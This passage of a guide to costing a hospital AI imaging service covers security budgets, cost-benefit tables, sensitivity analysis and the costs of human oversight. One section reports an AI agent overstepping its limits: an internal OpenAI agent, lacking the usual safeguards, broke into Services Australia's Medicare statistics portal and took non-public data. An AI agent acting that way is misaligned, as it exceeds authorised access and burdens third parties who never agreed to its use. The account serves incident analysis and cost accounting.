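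These figures are a poor basis for a hospital's budget. They are averages across about 7,500 hospital sites and about 528,000 offices of doctors and other professionals, and HHS allows an average of three hours for a penetration test. They cover only staff time, not software or equipment, and only work beyond what organisations already do. HHS had no reliable data on how many outdated medical devices are in use, so it left out the cost of protecting them.

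HHS judged incidents too hard to predict to estimate the rule's savings in the usual way, so it calculated how much the rule would have to achieve to cover its cost. It did this in two ways, both based on a yearly cost of about $2.25 billion to providers, insurers and suppliers.

| Unit of loss | Reduction needed in a year with many breaches | Reduction needed in a year with few |
|---|---|---|
| People affected, at about $500 each | 7% | 16% |
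| Large breaches, at about $11 million each | 30% | 59% |

Large breaches in 2023 cost about $52 billion when estimated from the cost per person, but about $8 billion when estimated from the cost per breach. HHS expects some of the measures to cut the cost of a large breach by 23.6%. That would meet the threshold based on cost per person but not the one based on cost per breach, unless the rule also prevented some breaches. Both thresholds leave out the employers' costs. Including them would roughly triple the thresholds if the benefits stayed the same.

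In December 2025 more than 100 health systems and other organisations asked HHS to withdraw the proposal, citing new financial burdens and unreasonable deadlines. Digital Health Insights notes that their letter gives no details of those burdens. Healthcare providers have a reason to stress the cost, since they would pay it, but 19.5 hours is implausibly little for a hospital with thousands of connected devices.

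HHS has since delayed the final rule from May 2026 to July 2027, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Feds push back HIPAA security rule overhaul to July 2027*. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine expects the final rule to adopt only some of the proposals. The current rule stays in effect in the meantime, so a US hospital should use it for the main estimate and treat the stricter proposal as a separate scenario.

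### Lost care and lost QALYs

The benefits HHS counted in money are savings on the costs of breaches, such as investigating them and notifying patients. It lists avoiding disruption to care among the benefits it could not quantify, but it describes one attack in detail.

In 2020 attackers cut off clinicians at a large US healthcare provider from patients' records, including individual chemotherapy plans. In the first week, its capacity for critical outpatient care fell by 40%, and visits for drugs given through a drip fell by 52%. Staff transferred many patients to other sites to limit delays.

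An analyst can turn a fall like this into QALYs by estimating how many patients miss care, how many of those are harmed and how much health each one loses. Suppose a cancer centre gives 1,000 infusions a week, one per patient, and 52% of them stop for a week. If other hospitals treat half of the 520 patients in time, and one in ten of the remaining 260 loses 0.2 QALYs, patients lose 5.2 QALYs in total. At $100,000 per QALY, that is $520,000, which a count of fines and repairs would not include.

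The same method gives part of the cost of the screening service's $1.5 million incident. The example assumes that the attack stops screening for four weeks and delays about 3,850 images, of which about 190 show disease, and that each patient with disease loses 0.01 QALYs because of the delay.

| Illustrative incident | Loss |
|---|---|
| Investigating the attack and restoring systems | $750,000 |
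| Notifying patients, legal work and fines | $500,000 |
| Outside readers for the delayed images, at $15 each | $60,000 |
| Health lost through late diagnosis (1.9 QALYs) | $190,000 |
| Total | $1,500,000 |

Lost health is only 13% of this loss because screening can usually wait a few weeks. For an AI that helps staff treat strokes, lost health could be most of the loss. Fines are a cost to the hospital, but for society they are only a transfer to the government.

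### A loss that fell on someone else

The organisation that runs an AI does not always bear the loss from an incident. On 19 June 2026 an OpenAI agent that was researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, had not bought the agent or agreed to its use.

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the breach from documents tabled in parliament. The agent, an internal one without the usual safeguards of public models, first tried and failed to get non-public data from another Australian health agency. It then hacked the Medicare portal and retrieved both public and non-public data. OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by 12 August but did not notify Services Australia until 10 September, 83 days after the breach. OpenAI sent the notice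 to an email address meant for tip-offs from the public, and staff first saw it almost 36 hours later.

OpenAI reported no evidence that the agent had accessed patient-level records, personal information or credentials, or deleted anything. Services Australia's security staff still had to confirm the flaw, harden the portal and investigate overnight, and the government set up a task force and a review. An analyst who counted only stolen records might miss this work and put the loss at zero. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* concludes that the incident mattered less for its immediate effects than for the gaps in preparedness it revealed.

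Suppose ten people spent four weeks on a response like this. At HHS's rate of about $120 an hour for a security analyst, their time would cost $192,000. That cost would not appear in the AI operator's accounts unless the victim recovered the money from the operator, but an evaluation from society's perspective should include it.

Ordinary breaches also create costs for third parties. Services Australia's *Data matching activities for third party organisation data breaches* describes how the agency compares its customer records with data from breaches at other organisations, including one at Partnered Health in June 2026.

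The screening service's image reader cannot browse other organisations' websites, so its exposure to this risk is close to zero. A hospital that gives an agent internet access should add other organisations' losses to L. It can also require the supplier to report incidents to a named contact within a fixed time, which costs little and could have shortened the 83 days.

### How much to spend on controls

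Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb of the University of Maryland published the best-known model of this choice in 2002. An organisation spends z on security, which lowers the chance of an incident from S₀ to S(z). It chooses z to maximise

(S₀ − S(z)) × L − z

The best amount is the point where one more dollar of spending reduces the expected loss by exactly one dollar. The model assumes that each extra dollar helps less than the one before. One curve with this property is S(z) = S₀ × e^(−az), where a measures how effective the spending is. The best amount is then

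z* = ln(a × S₀ × L) ÷ a

The optimal spending is a share ln(k) ÷ k of the expected loss without any spending, S₀ × L, where k = a × S₀ × L. This share is largest when k is about 2.72, at 1/e, or about 37%. If controls work poorly, few are worth buying, and if they work very well, a small amount is enough. Gordon and Loeb also studied curves of the form S₀ ÷ (1 + az)^b, with b at least 1. For these, the largest share is (b ÷ (b + 1))^(b + 1), which is 25% when b is 1 and approaches 37% as b grows.

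The result is therefore an upper limit on spending, not a recommended budget. It applies to the loss expected without the spending, so it would be a mistake to compare the cost of the screening service's controls with 37% of its remaining $30,000 loss.

Suppose that without the extra spending the service faces a 10% yearly chance of the $1.5 million incident, an expected loss of $150,000 a year. The planned $71,100 a year ($60,000 plus the yearly share of the testing) lowers the chance to 2%. If the chance falls exponentially with spending, the best amount to spend is about $54,000 a year, or 36% of the expected loss, which leaves a chance of about 2.9%.

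| Illustrative yearly figures | Spending | Expected loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra spending | $0 | $150,000 | $150,000 |
| Best amount on the curve | $54,000 | $44,200 | $98,200 |
| Planned amount | $71,100 | $30,000 | $101,100 |

If the hospital budgets $17,000 too much, its total cost rises by only about $2,900 a year, because the total changes slowly near the best amount. Spending nothing would cost it $52,000.

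The 37% ceiling assumes that a single organisation cares only about its own average loss, and that spending lowers the chance of an incident but not its size. If the incident also cost other people $1.5 million, the best amount for the hospital to spend, counting everyone's losses, would be about $84,600, above its own ceiling of about $55,000.

The curves also assume that a hospital can buy security in small amounts, each with a smaller effect than the last. But controls often come as a single purchase. If a $25,000 control almost eliminated an expected loss of $30,000, it would be worth buying, even though it costs 83% of that loss.

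### Working with a weak probability

Nobody can measure p well for a single hospital, where p is the yearly chance of an incident. A hospital with a 2% yearly chance has about a 90% chance of going five years without an incident, but one with a 45% yearly chance still has about a 5% chance of doing so. Estimating a 2% rate to within one percentage point would take about 750 hospital-years of comparable records.

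National counts give only a wide range for a hospital's yearly chance of a breach. Healthcare organisations reported about 500 breaches to HHS in 2025. Dividing by all 1.8 million providers, insurers and suppliers gives a chance of about 0.03%. If every breach had happened at one of the 3,095 companies that run US hospitals, the chance would be about 16%. The true rate for hospitals is between the two, and an AI would cause only part of it.

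Past rates can also go out of date quickly. Large US health-data breaches rose from 302 in 2018 to 725 in 2023. The Straits Times' *Australia warns of ‘unprecedented’ AI threat* (2026) reports that Australia's cybersecurity agency issued more than 4,400 warnings in a year, up 80%, although closer monitoring could explain part of the rise. The agency also warns in *Defending against AI-enabled cyber attacks* (2026) that attackers using AI may develop ways to exploit a flaw within hours and target many victims at once. Hospitals that share a supplier could then suffer incidents at the same time, a risk that an average yearly rate doesn't show.

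An evaluation can still be useful if it gives ranges for p and L. The highest loss in the next table is IBM's figure for the average cost of a healthcare breach in 2025, as Digital Health Insights reports it.

| Yearly chance | Expected loss if L is $500,000 | If L is $1.5 million | If L is $7.4 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | $2,500 | $7,500 | $37,000 |
| 2% | $10,000 | $30,000 | $148,000 |
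| 10% | $50,000 | $150,000 | $740,000 |

A security team can often judge whether the chance of an incident is above a break-even point even when it cannot estimate the chance itself. A control that costs $12,000 a year and guards against a $1.5 million incident pays for itself if it lowers the yearly chance of that incident by 0.8 percentage points. The whole $71,100 package needs to lower the chance by 4.7 points, so the package is worthwhile if the chance without it would be at least 6.7%.

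The same calculation can test the deployment. Under selective review, the screening service has $25,900 of its $97,000 yearly saving left after paying for controls, readiness and testing, so it saves money overall only if the yearly chance of the $1.5 million incident is below about 1.7%. No data could reliably distinguish 1.7% from the assumed 2%. Under full review, the service costs more than the specialists even if there is no chance of an incident.

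### Security costs in the screening service

| Illustrative figures | Once | Per year |
|---|---|---|
| Testing defences before launch | $50,000 | |
| Controls and readiness | | $60,000 |
| Expected loss: 2% of $1.5 million | | $30,000 |
| Total | $50,000 | $90,000 |

With the one-off testing spread over five years, security costs $101,100 a year, or about $2.02 an image.

| Illustrative change compared with specialists, per year | Selective review | Full review |
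|---|---|---|
| Saving after review and monitoring | $97,000 | −$23,000 |
| Security | −$101,100 | −$101,100 |
| Saving left | −$4,100 | −$124,100 |

Selective review no longer saves money, even without counting the $170,000 of extra harm to patients. At 10,000 images a year, controls, readiness and testing alone would cost about $7.11 an image, almost two thirds of the $11 the AI appeared to save.

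## Adding up the result and testing it

With full review and every layer counted, the screening service costs $124,100 a year more than its specialists do now. Most of that loss is the $116,400 a year for installation and support, which the hospital budgeted before it had a firm offer. If the supplier agrees to connect the AI to the image archive for $80,000 instead of $300,000 and to include technical support in the licence fee, the one-off costs come to $250,000: $80,000 for integration, $120,000 for local testing and $50,000 for testing the defences.

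### Spreading one-off costs over the years

An analyst can turn a one-off cost K into an equal yearly amount over n years, at a discount rate r, with this formula:

Yearly cost = K × r ÷ (1 − (1 + r)^−n)

For $250,000 over five years at 3%, the annual cost is $7,500 ÷ 0.1374, or about $54,600. US evaluations customarily use 3%, and using 3.5% would add only about $800 a year.

Dividing $250,000 by five gives $50,000, which is too low because it ignores what the hospital could have done with the money in the meantime. The *National Guidelines for the Economic Evaluation of Health Technologies in Ireland* (2025), from Ireland's Health Information and Quality Authority (HIQA), split each year's cost into the value the asset loses that year and the opportunity cost of the value it had left at the start of the year. In the first year of the screening service, that is $50,000 plus 3% of $250,000,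 or $57,500. By the fifth year it has fallen to $51,500. This method and the formula both add up to $250,000 in today's money, but the formula gives a single yearly figure, which is easier to compare with other yearly costs.

The number of years matters more than the discount rate. If the hospital replaces the system after three years, the yearly cost rises to $88,400. An analyst who assumes five years when the contract runs for three understates the cost by about 38%.

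The hospital should include the $54,600 for one-off costs when deciding whether to install the system. Once it has spent the $250,000, it can't recover that money, so it should leave the cost out when deciding whether to continue. Continuing can therefore be worthwhile even if installing the system was not.

### The assembled result

The next table assumes that the AI with full review is as accurate as the specialists are now. In that review, specialists spend two minutes on each of the 50,000 images and catch 60% of the AI's harmful errors.

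| Illustrative figures | Per image | Per year |
|---|---|---|
| Specialist reading no longer needed | $15.00 | $750,000 |
| AI licence | −$4.00 | −$200,000 |
| Apparent saving | $11.00 | $550,000 |
| Human review | −$6.00 | −$300,000 |
| Monitoring | −$2.60 | −$130,000 |
| Security | −$1.80 | −$90,000 |
| One-off costs, spread over five years | −$1.09 | −$54,600 |
| Result | −$0.49 | −$24,600 |

An apparent saving of $550,000 has become a loss of about $24,600 a year. Over the five years, the loss is about $112,600 in today's money.

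The other levels of oversight do worse once the analysis counts the harm to patients.

| Illustrative figures per year | Saving compared with specialists | Extra harm compared with specialists | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | $275,400 | $500,000 | −$224,600 |
| AI with selective review | $95,400 | $170,000 | −$74,600 |
| AI with full review | −$24,600 | $0 | −$24,600 |

Dropping review saves $300,000 and stops specialists from overturning correct reports, which is worth another $100,000. But 120 more harmful errors reach patients each year and cost $600,000, so the hospital ends up $200,000 worse off than with full review.

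Selective review would be the best option if it caught as many errors as full review, because it would save $95,400 a year at no extra harm and specialists would overturn fewer correct reports. But if reviewers still catch only 60% of the errors they look at, the 30% of images chosen for review would have to contain all of the AI's harmful errors to match full review. If longer checks raised the catch rate to 84%, those images would still need to contain about 71% of the errors. Ahuja found an AI's stated confidence to be a weak guide, so the hospital should not assume that either condition would be met.

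On these figures, the hospital should keep its specialists reading unaided. However, the loss from using the AI with full review is only 3% of what the hospital now spends on reading, and an error in one of the inputs could easily account for a gap that small.

### Changing one assumption at a time

In a one-way sensitivity analysis, the analyst varies one input across its plausible range and holds the others at their best estimates. HIQA suggests varying a cost by 20% in each direction when there is no evidence of how much it varies. Analysts usually plot the results as bars with the most influential input at the top, in a chart called a tornado plot for its shape. The table shows a one-way analysis for full review, along with a threshold analysis, which finds the value of each input at which the decision changes.

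| Input and best estimate | Range tested | Yearly result across the range | Value at which the AI breaks even |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catch rate, 60% | 20% to 88% | −$424,600 to $255,400 | 62.5% |
| Specialist time per image without AI, 5 min | 4 to 6 min | −$174,600 to $125,400 | 5 min 10 s |
| Yearly chance of a security incident, 2% | 10% to 0.5% | −$144,600 to −$2,100 | 0.36% |
| Review time per image, 2 min | 2.4 to 1.6 min | −$84,600 to $35,400 | 1 min 50 s |
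| Images a year, 50,000 | 40,000 to 60,000 | −$74,600 to $25,400 | About 54,900 |
| Licence per image, $4.00 | $4.80 to $3.20 | −$64,600 to $15,400 | $3.51 |
| Monitoring, $130,000 | $156,000 to $104,000 | −$50,600 to $1,400 | $105,400 |
| Life of the system, 5 years | 3 to 7 years | −$58,400 to −$10,100 | Just under 10 years |
| Discount rate, 3% | 10% to 0% | −$35,900 to −$20,000 | None |

Each image saves $5 after the costs of the licence and the review, so the service needs about 54,900 images a year to cover its $274,600 of fixed costs. Without the costs of oversight and security, the break-even volume was about 10,600.

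The catch rate has by far the widest effect, because each percentage point is worth $10,000 a year. At 20%, the rate for inexperienced readers in the mammogram experiment, the loss grows by $400,000. Varying the catch rate by 20% in each direction would have missed this, because it would have covered only 48% to 72%. Adding monitoring and security costs raises the break-even catch rate from about 47% to 62.5%, so catching 60 of 100 planted errors would no longer be enough to favour the AI.

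The gap is also small in terms of health. At a threshold of $50,000 per QALY, a gain of half a QALY a year across all 50,000 images, equal to six months of full health for one patient, would close it. On the earlier assumption that each harmful error costs $5,000, so would five fewer errors a year. No trial of realistic size could show that two ways of reading differ by less than five errors in 50,000 images, so the whole result depends on the assumption that the AI deployment is "as accurate as current reading".

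The table omits some influential assumptions. HIQA warns that a budget holder may find it hard to turn a reduced need for staff into savings. The result includes $450,000 of freed specialist time as a benefit of the AI. If the specialists could put only 80% of that time to good use, the loss would grow to $114,600. The result also leaves out drift. If the AI's sensitivity fell from 90% to 80% once every five years, and the monthly sample revealed the fall after 3.1 months, the extra errors would cost about $20,700 a year.

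One-way analysis can also mislead when changing one input also changes another. The table shows a net gain of $35,400 if checks take 1.6 minutes instead of 2, but only if reviewers still catch as many errors. On the curve used earlier for shallow and deep checks, they would catch about 52% instead of 60%. The hospital would save $60,000 on review but lose about $80,000 through the additional missed errors, so its loss would grow to about $45,000.

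### Changing every assumption at once

Probabilistic sensitivity analysis varies all the uncertain inputs at once. The analyst gives each input a probability distribution, which describes the values it could take and how likely each is. A computer then draws one value for every input, calculates the result, and repeats this thousands of times. The average of the results is the best estimate, and their spread shows how uncertain it is.

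Fenwick, Steuten and colleagues (2020), in *Value of Information Analysis for Research Decisions*, recommend giving every uncertain input a distribution. If analysts have no data on an input, such as the chance of a security incident, they should give it a wide distribution, based on experts' judgement if necessary. They are often tempted to leave out the distribution, but the input then keeps one fixed value in every run, as if the least known figure in the analysis were certain.

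The number of runs matters less than the distributions. HIQA prefers the random error in the average to be below 5% of the spread of the results, which takes about 400 runs. Ten thousand runs reduce it to 1%.

Suppose the hospital describes its five main unknowns with independent bell-shaped distributions. The standard deviation is the usual measure of spread, and about two thirds of draws from each distribution fall within one standard deviation of its best estimate.

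| Illustrative unknown | Best estimate | Standard deviation | Effect on the yearly result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catch rate | 60% | 10 points | $100,000 |
| Specialist time without AI | 5 min | 0.3 min | $45,000 |
| Review time | 2 min | 0.2 min | $30,000 |
| Security costs | $90,000 | $20,000 | $20,000 |
| Monitoring costs | $130,000 | $13,000 | $13,000 |

Because the result is a simple sum of these parts, a formula gives the answer that thousands of random draws would approach. The average is still −$24,600, with a standard deviation of about $116,000, and the AI has a 42% chance of coming out ahead.

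Analysts often plot such a percentage across a range of thresholds, as a cost-effectiveness acceptability curve. The percentage is a poor basis for a decision because it doesn't reflect the size of the gains and losses. Software with a 60% chance of gaining a hospital $10,000 and a 40% chance of losing it $50,000 is more likely than not to be worthwhile, but on average it loses $14,000. A hospital that can absorb an occasional loss should choose the option with the best average result. For now, the screening service should not install the AI.

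Probabilistic analysis covers only uncertainty about the inputs. If the analyst has left out a cost or misunderstood how staff work, every draw contains the same mistake. Separate scenarios, such as one in which salaried specialists have no other work to move to, are a better way to test for such mistakes.

### What is most worth measuring

The 42% also means the hospital has a large chance of turning down a good system. The value of further information is the average gain from knowing more before deciding.

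If the hospital could learn the true value of every input in advance, it would install the AI in the 42% of cases where the AI is better, gaining an average of about $84,000 a year in those cases. In the other cases it would turn the AI down, as it would have done anyway. Perfect information is therefore worth 0.42 × $84,000, or about $35,100 a year. No study can supply perfect information, so research that costs more than this is not worth doing.

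Fenwick and colleagues illustrate the calculation with three treatments and five simulated runs. They measure each treatment by its net health benefit, which is the QALYs it adds minus the QALYs its cost would buy elsewhere. The treatment with the best average produces a net benefit of 13 QALYs per patient. Choosing the best treatment in each run would produce an average of 15, so perfect information is worth 2 QALYs per patient. For 100 patients a year over five years, that comes to 943 QALYs after discounting, or about $47 million at $50,000 per QALY.

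The same calculation can value knowledge of one input at a time.

| Illustrative unknown | Value of knowing it exactly, per year |
|---|---|
| Catch rate | $28,800 |
| Specialist time without AI | $8,300 |
| Review time | $3,500 |
| Security costs | $1,100 |
| Monitoring costs | $150 |

These values add up to more than $35,100 because one piece of information can make another unnecessary. For example, if the hospital learned that reviewers catch 85% of errors, it would install the AI regardless of the monitoring cost.

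The catch rate is the input most worth measuring. A test on 100 images with planted errors would capture about $24,900 of the $28,800, for about $600 of specialist time. A test on 400 images would capture about $27,700. The extra 300 images would therefore add $2,800 a year for another $1,800 of specialist time, which is probably worth it if preparing them is cheap.

Fenwick and colleagues argue that an unknown is worth paying to resolve only if it could change the decision. The chance of a security incident could be a quarter of the hospital's estimate or five times as high. But the AI loses money at every value in the range tested, so a better estimate on its own would be unlikely to change the decision.

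Measuring first also avoids a commitment the hospital cannot undo. If it spent $250,000 on installation and testing and then found a catch rate of 50%, the AI would lose about $70,000 a year, even ignoring the money already spent, and the hospital would have to remove it. Fenwick and colleagues discuss similar cases, in which a payer may do better to fund a new technology only for patients in a study until the results arrive. Other patients have to wait, however, which matters more for an AI that improves health than for one that mainly saves staff time.

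The value of a test also depends on how long its result stays true. Over five years, the 100-image test is worth about $114,000 in today's money. If the supplier replaces the AI after 18 months and reviewers have to learn new kinds of mistake, the test is worth only about $37,000.

### Why results go out of date

An AI product may have a new version, a new price and a different error rate within a year, whereas a new drug is usually still the same molecule ten years later. HIQA notes that any evaluation can become out of date relatively quickly, and recommends separate scenarios for changes the analyst expects.

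The price of running AI has changed fastest. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, written for the research group Epoch AI, Roodman and Bye (2026) calculated the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games of skill. That cost falls about 13-fold a year, though the rate slows from about 75-fold a year when a level of performance is new to 4.7-fold two years later. Other estimates cited in *The Price of Progress* (2025) range from about 3-fold to 1,000-fold a year, depending on the task and the level of performance. Roodman and Bye caution that test scores are an imperfect guide to what customers pay.

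Reviewers' wages do not fall like this, and a specialist still needs about two minutes to check an image. The next table shows what happens to the screening service if its licence fee falls 13-fold and nothing else changes.

| Illustrative yearly figures | Now | Licence 13 times cheaper | Free AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licence | $200,000 | $15,400 | $0 |
| Human review and monitoring | $430,000 | $430,000 | $430,000 |
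| Security | $90,000 | $90,000 | $90,000 |
| One-off costs | $54,600 | $54,600 | $54,600 |
| Total | $774,600 | $590,000 | $574,600 |
| Share spent on oversight and security | 67% | 88% | 90% |
| Result compared with specialists | −$24,600 | $160,000 | $175,400 |

One year of falling AI prices would give the hospital almost all the savings that lower prices could bring. Even if the AI were free, using it safely would still cost $574,600 a year, so only cheaper oversight or security could reduce the total much further.

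The licence fee will probably fall more slowly than the price of computing, because it also pays for regulatory approval, sales staff, support and profit. If computing makes up $0.50 of the $4 fee and the supplier passes on the whole saving, a 13-fold fall in the price of computing saves about $23,100 a year and leaves the service about $1,500 short of breaking even. But a 12% cut in the licence fee would be enough to break even, and a hospital could get that by negotiating. Because the result is so close, the hospital should record its date, the version of the AI and the price it assumes, and repeat the calculation whenever the version or price changes.

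Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, extend this reasoning to the whole economy. In their model, the cost of automating a task falls exponentially, but human time and experience limit how far the cost of verifying the work can fall. AI can therefore do more and more work that people can't afford to check. They predict that using AI without checking its work will become profitable for individual firms, while much of the risk falls on others.

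The model is theoretical, and it may understate how much technology can reduce the cost of checking. An AI that points specialists to the images most likely to be wrong helps them find more errors per minute of review, and language models already write marking criteria for a tiny fraction of what clinicians charge. Catalini and colleagues object that an AI that checks another AI may miss the same errors and create false confidence. This is a serious objection, but a hospital can test for the problem by planting errors and comparing how many each checker finds.

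### Whether oversight will shrink as AI improves

The costs of oversight might also fall simply because better systems need less of it. The practitioners interviewed for *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026) mostly expect this. They say a person now normally approves each output, and they expect that role to loosen into general supervision as confidence grows. One, who works in the energy industry, described a plan to "incrementally release the human".

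The argument can be strong. Suppose a new version of the screening service halves the rate of harmful errors, from 0.4% to 0.2%.

| Illustrative net benefit per year, compared with specialists | Error rate 0.4% | Error rate 0.2% |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | −$224,600 | $275,400 |
| AI with selective review | −$74,600 | $245,400 |
| AI with full review, 60% catch rate | −$24,600 | $175,400 |
| AI with full review, 40% catch rate | −$224,600 | $75,400 |

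At the lower error rate, the unreviewed AI goes from the worst choice to the best. Full review would cost $300,000 a year, prevent $300,000 of harm from missed errors and cause $100,000 of harm by overturning correct reports, so a hospital that kept it would lose $100,000 a year compared with using the AI alone. AI systems have improved quickly enough that the error rate could plausibly halve during a contract.

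But a better AI also makes review harder. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) draws on research in which inspectors miss a larger share of faults when faults are rare, and concludes that the cost of checking very accurate output can rise. It also cites a model by Bastani and Cachon in which an employer must pay supervisors more to stay vigilant as the AI improves. These findings weaken the case for keeping full review as errors become rare, since the hospital would be paying for checks that catch less, but they do not prove that the AI is safe without full review.

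Total harm can also rise while accuracy improves. *Flow-by-Flow* gives the example of an agency that reviews applications. If AI triples the number of applications and better screening halves the error rate, harmful approvals rise by half. The same calculation would apply to a hospital that used a cheaper AI to screen three times as many people, although three times as many people could also benefit.

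*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) considers the stronger claim that technical progress will make human oversight unnecessary, and argues that this depends on advances nobody has yet demonstrated. A hospital can leave that general question open, but it has to know the error rate on its own patients for the version of the system it is using.

The screening service could use its random re-reading to test whether the error rate has fallen. Suppose it re-reads 5,000 images and decides beforehand to reduce review only if it finds 12 or fewer harmful errors. If the error rate is still 0.4%, the AI has about a 4% chance of passing by luck. If the rate has fallen to 0.2%, the chance of passing is about 79%. At $15 an image, the test costs $75,000. The $100,000 a year saved by dropping full review would repay that in nine months. At the service's usual 200 images a month, the test would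 take 25 months, and the supplier would probably have changed the AI by then.

Records from ordinary review cannot replace this test. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) suggests comparing how often reviewers override a machine with its measured error rate, since an operator who never overrides a machine that makes errors is not really reviewing. If reviewers in the screening service changed 5 reports a month instead of the expected 18, the AI might have improved or the reviewers might have stopped looking, and the count alone would not show which. Planted errors show whether the reviewers are still alert, and random re-reading shows whether the AI has improved.

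Reviewers' approval is even weaker evidence. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* warns against using users' ratings to measure the quality of oversight and recommends checking them against independent measures. In the third study of the web-browsing agent, people became more confident in wrong answers without catching more of them.

### A checklist for someone else's evaluation

A hospital usually reads evaluations written by others, often with funding from the supplier. The CHEERS-AI checklist from Elvidge and colleagues covers what authors should report, including the version of the AI and any important differences between the patients in its training data and those in the study. The following list is for readers deciding whether to rely on the result.

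| What to check | Sign that it has gone wrong |
|---|---|
| **Version:** the study tested the version on sale | The accuracy comes from an earlier version, or the report names none |
| **Comparator:** the alternative is what the hospital would really do | The AI competes only with the most expensive form of care |
| **Oversight:** the report states who checks which outputs, for how long and with what power to correct them | "A clinician reviews the output", with no minutes and no share of cases |
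| **Matching:** the accuracy and the costs describe the same level of review | Specialists checked every result in the accuracy study, but the costs include no specialist time |
| **Staff time:** someone timed the review, including second opinions and disagreements | The time comes from the supplier, from a survey of users or from a median |
| **Freed time:** the report states what staff will do with the time saved | Salaried staff appear as a cash saving |
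| **Catch rate:** the researchers measured it with known errors | Reviewers catch everything, or the report gives only how often they agreed with the AI |
| **Monitoring:** the budget pays people to act on warnings | The only item is a dashboard |
| **Security:** the costs include prevention, recovery and expected loss | There is no security cost, or it is zero because nothing has happened yet |
| **One-off costs:** the analyst spread them over a realistic life | The system outlives its contract, or installation is free |
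| **Volume:** the number of cases matches the reader's hospital | The report gives a cost per case but not the volume behind it |
| **Double counting:** each cost and benefit appears once | Maintenance appears both in the fee and as a separate cost |
| **Uncertainty:** the weakest inputs have the widest ranges | Every cost varies by 20% and the catch rate stays fixed |
| **Date:** the prices are current, and the report states what would change the result | The verdict depends on a price or an error rate from two versions ago |
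| **Interests:** readers can rerun the model with their own figures | The supplier paid, the headline uses the most favourable perspective and the model is private |
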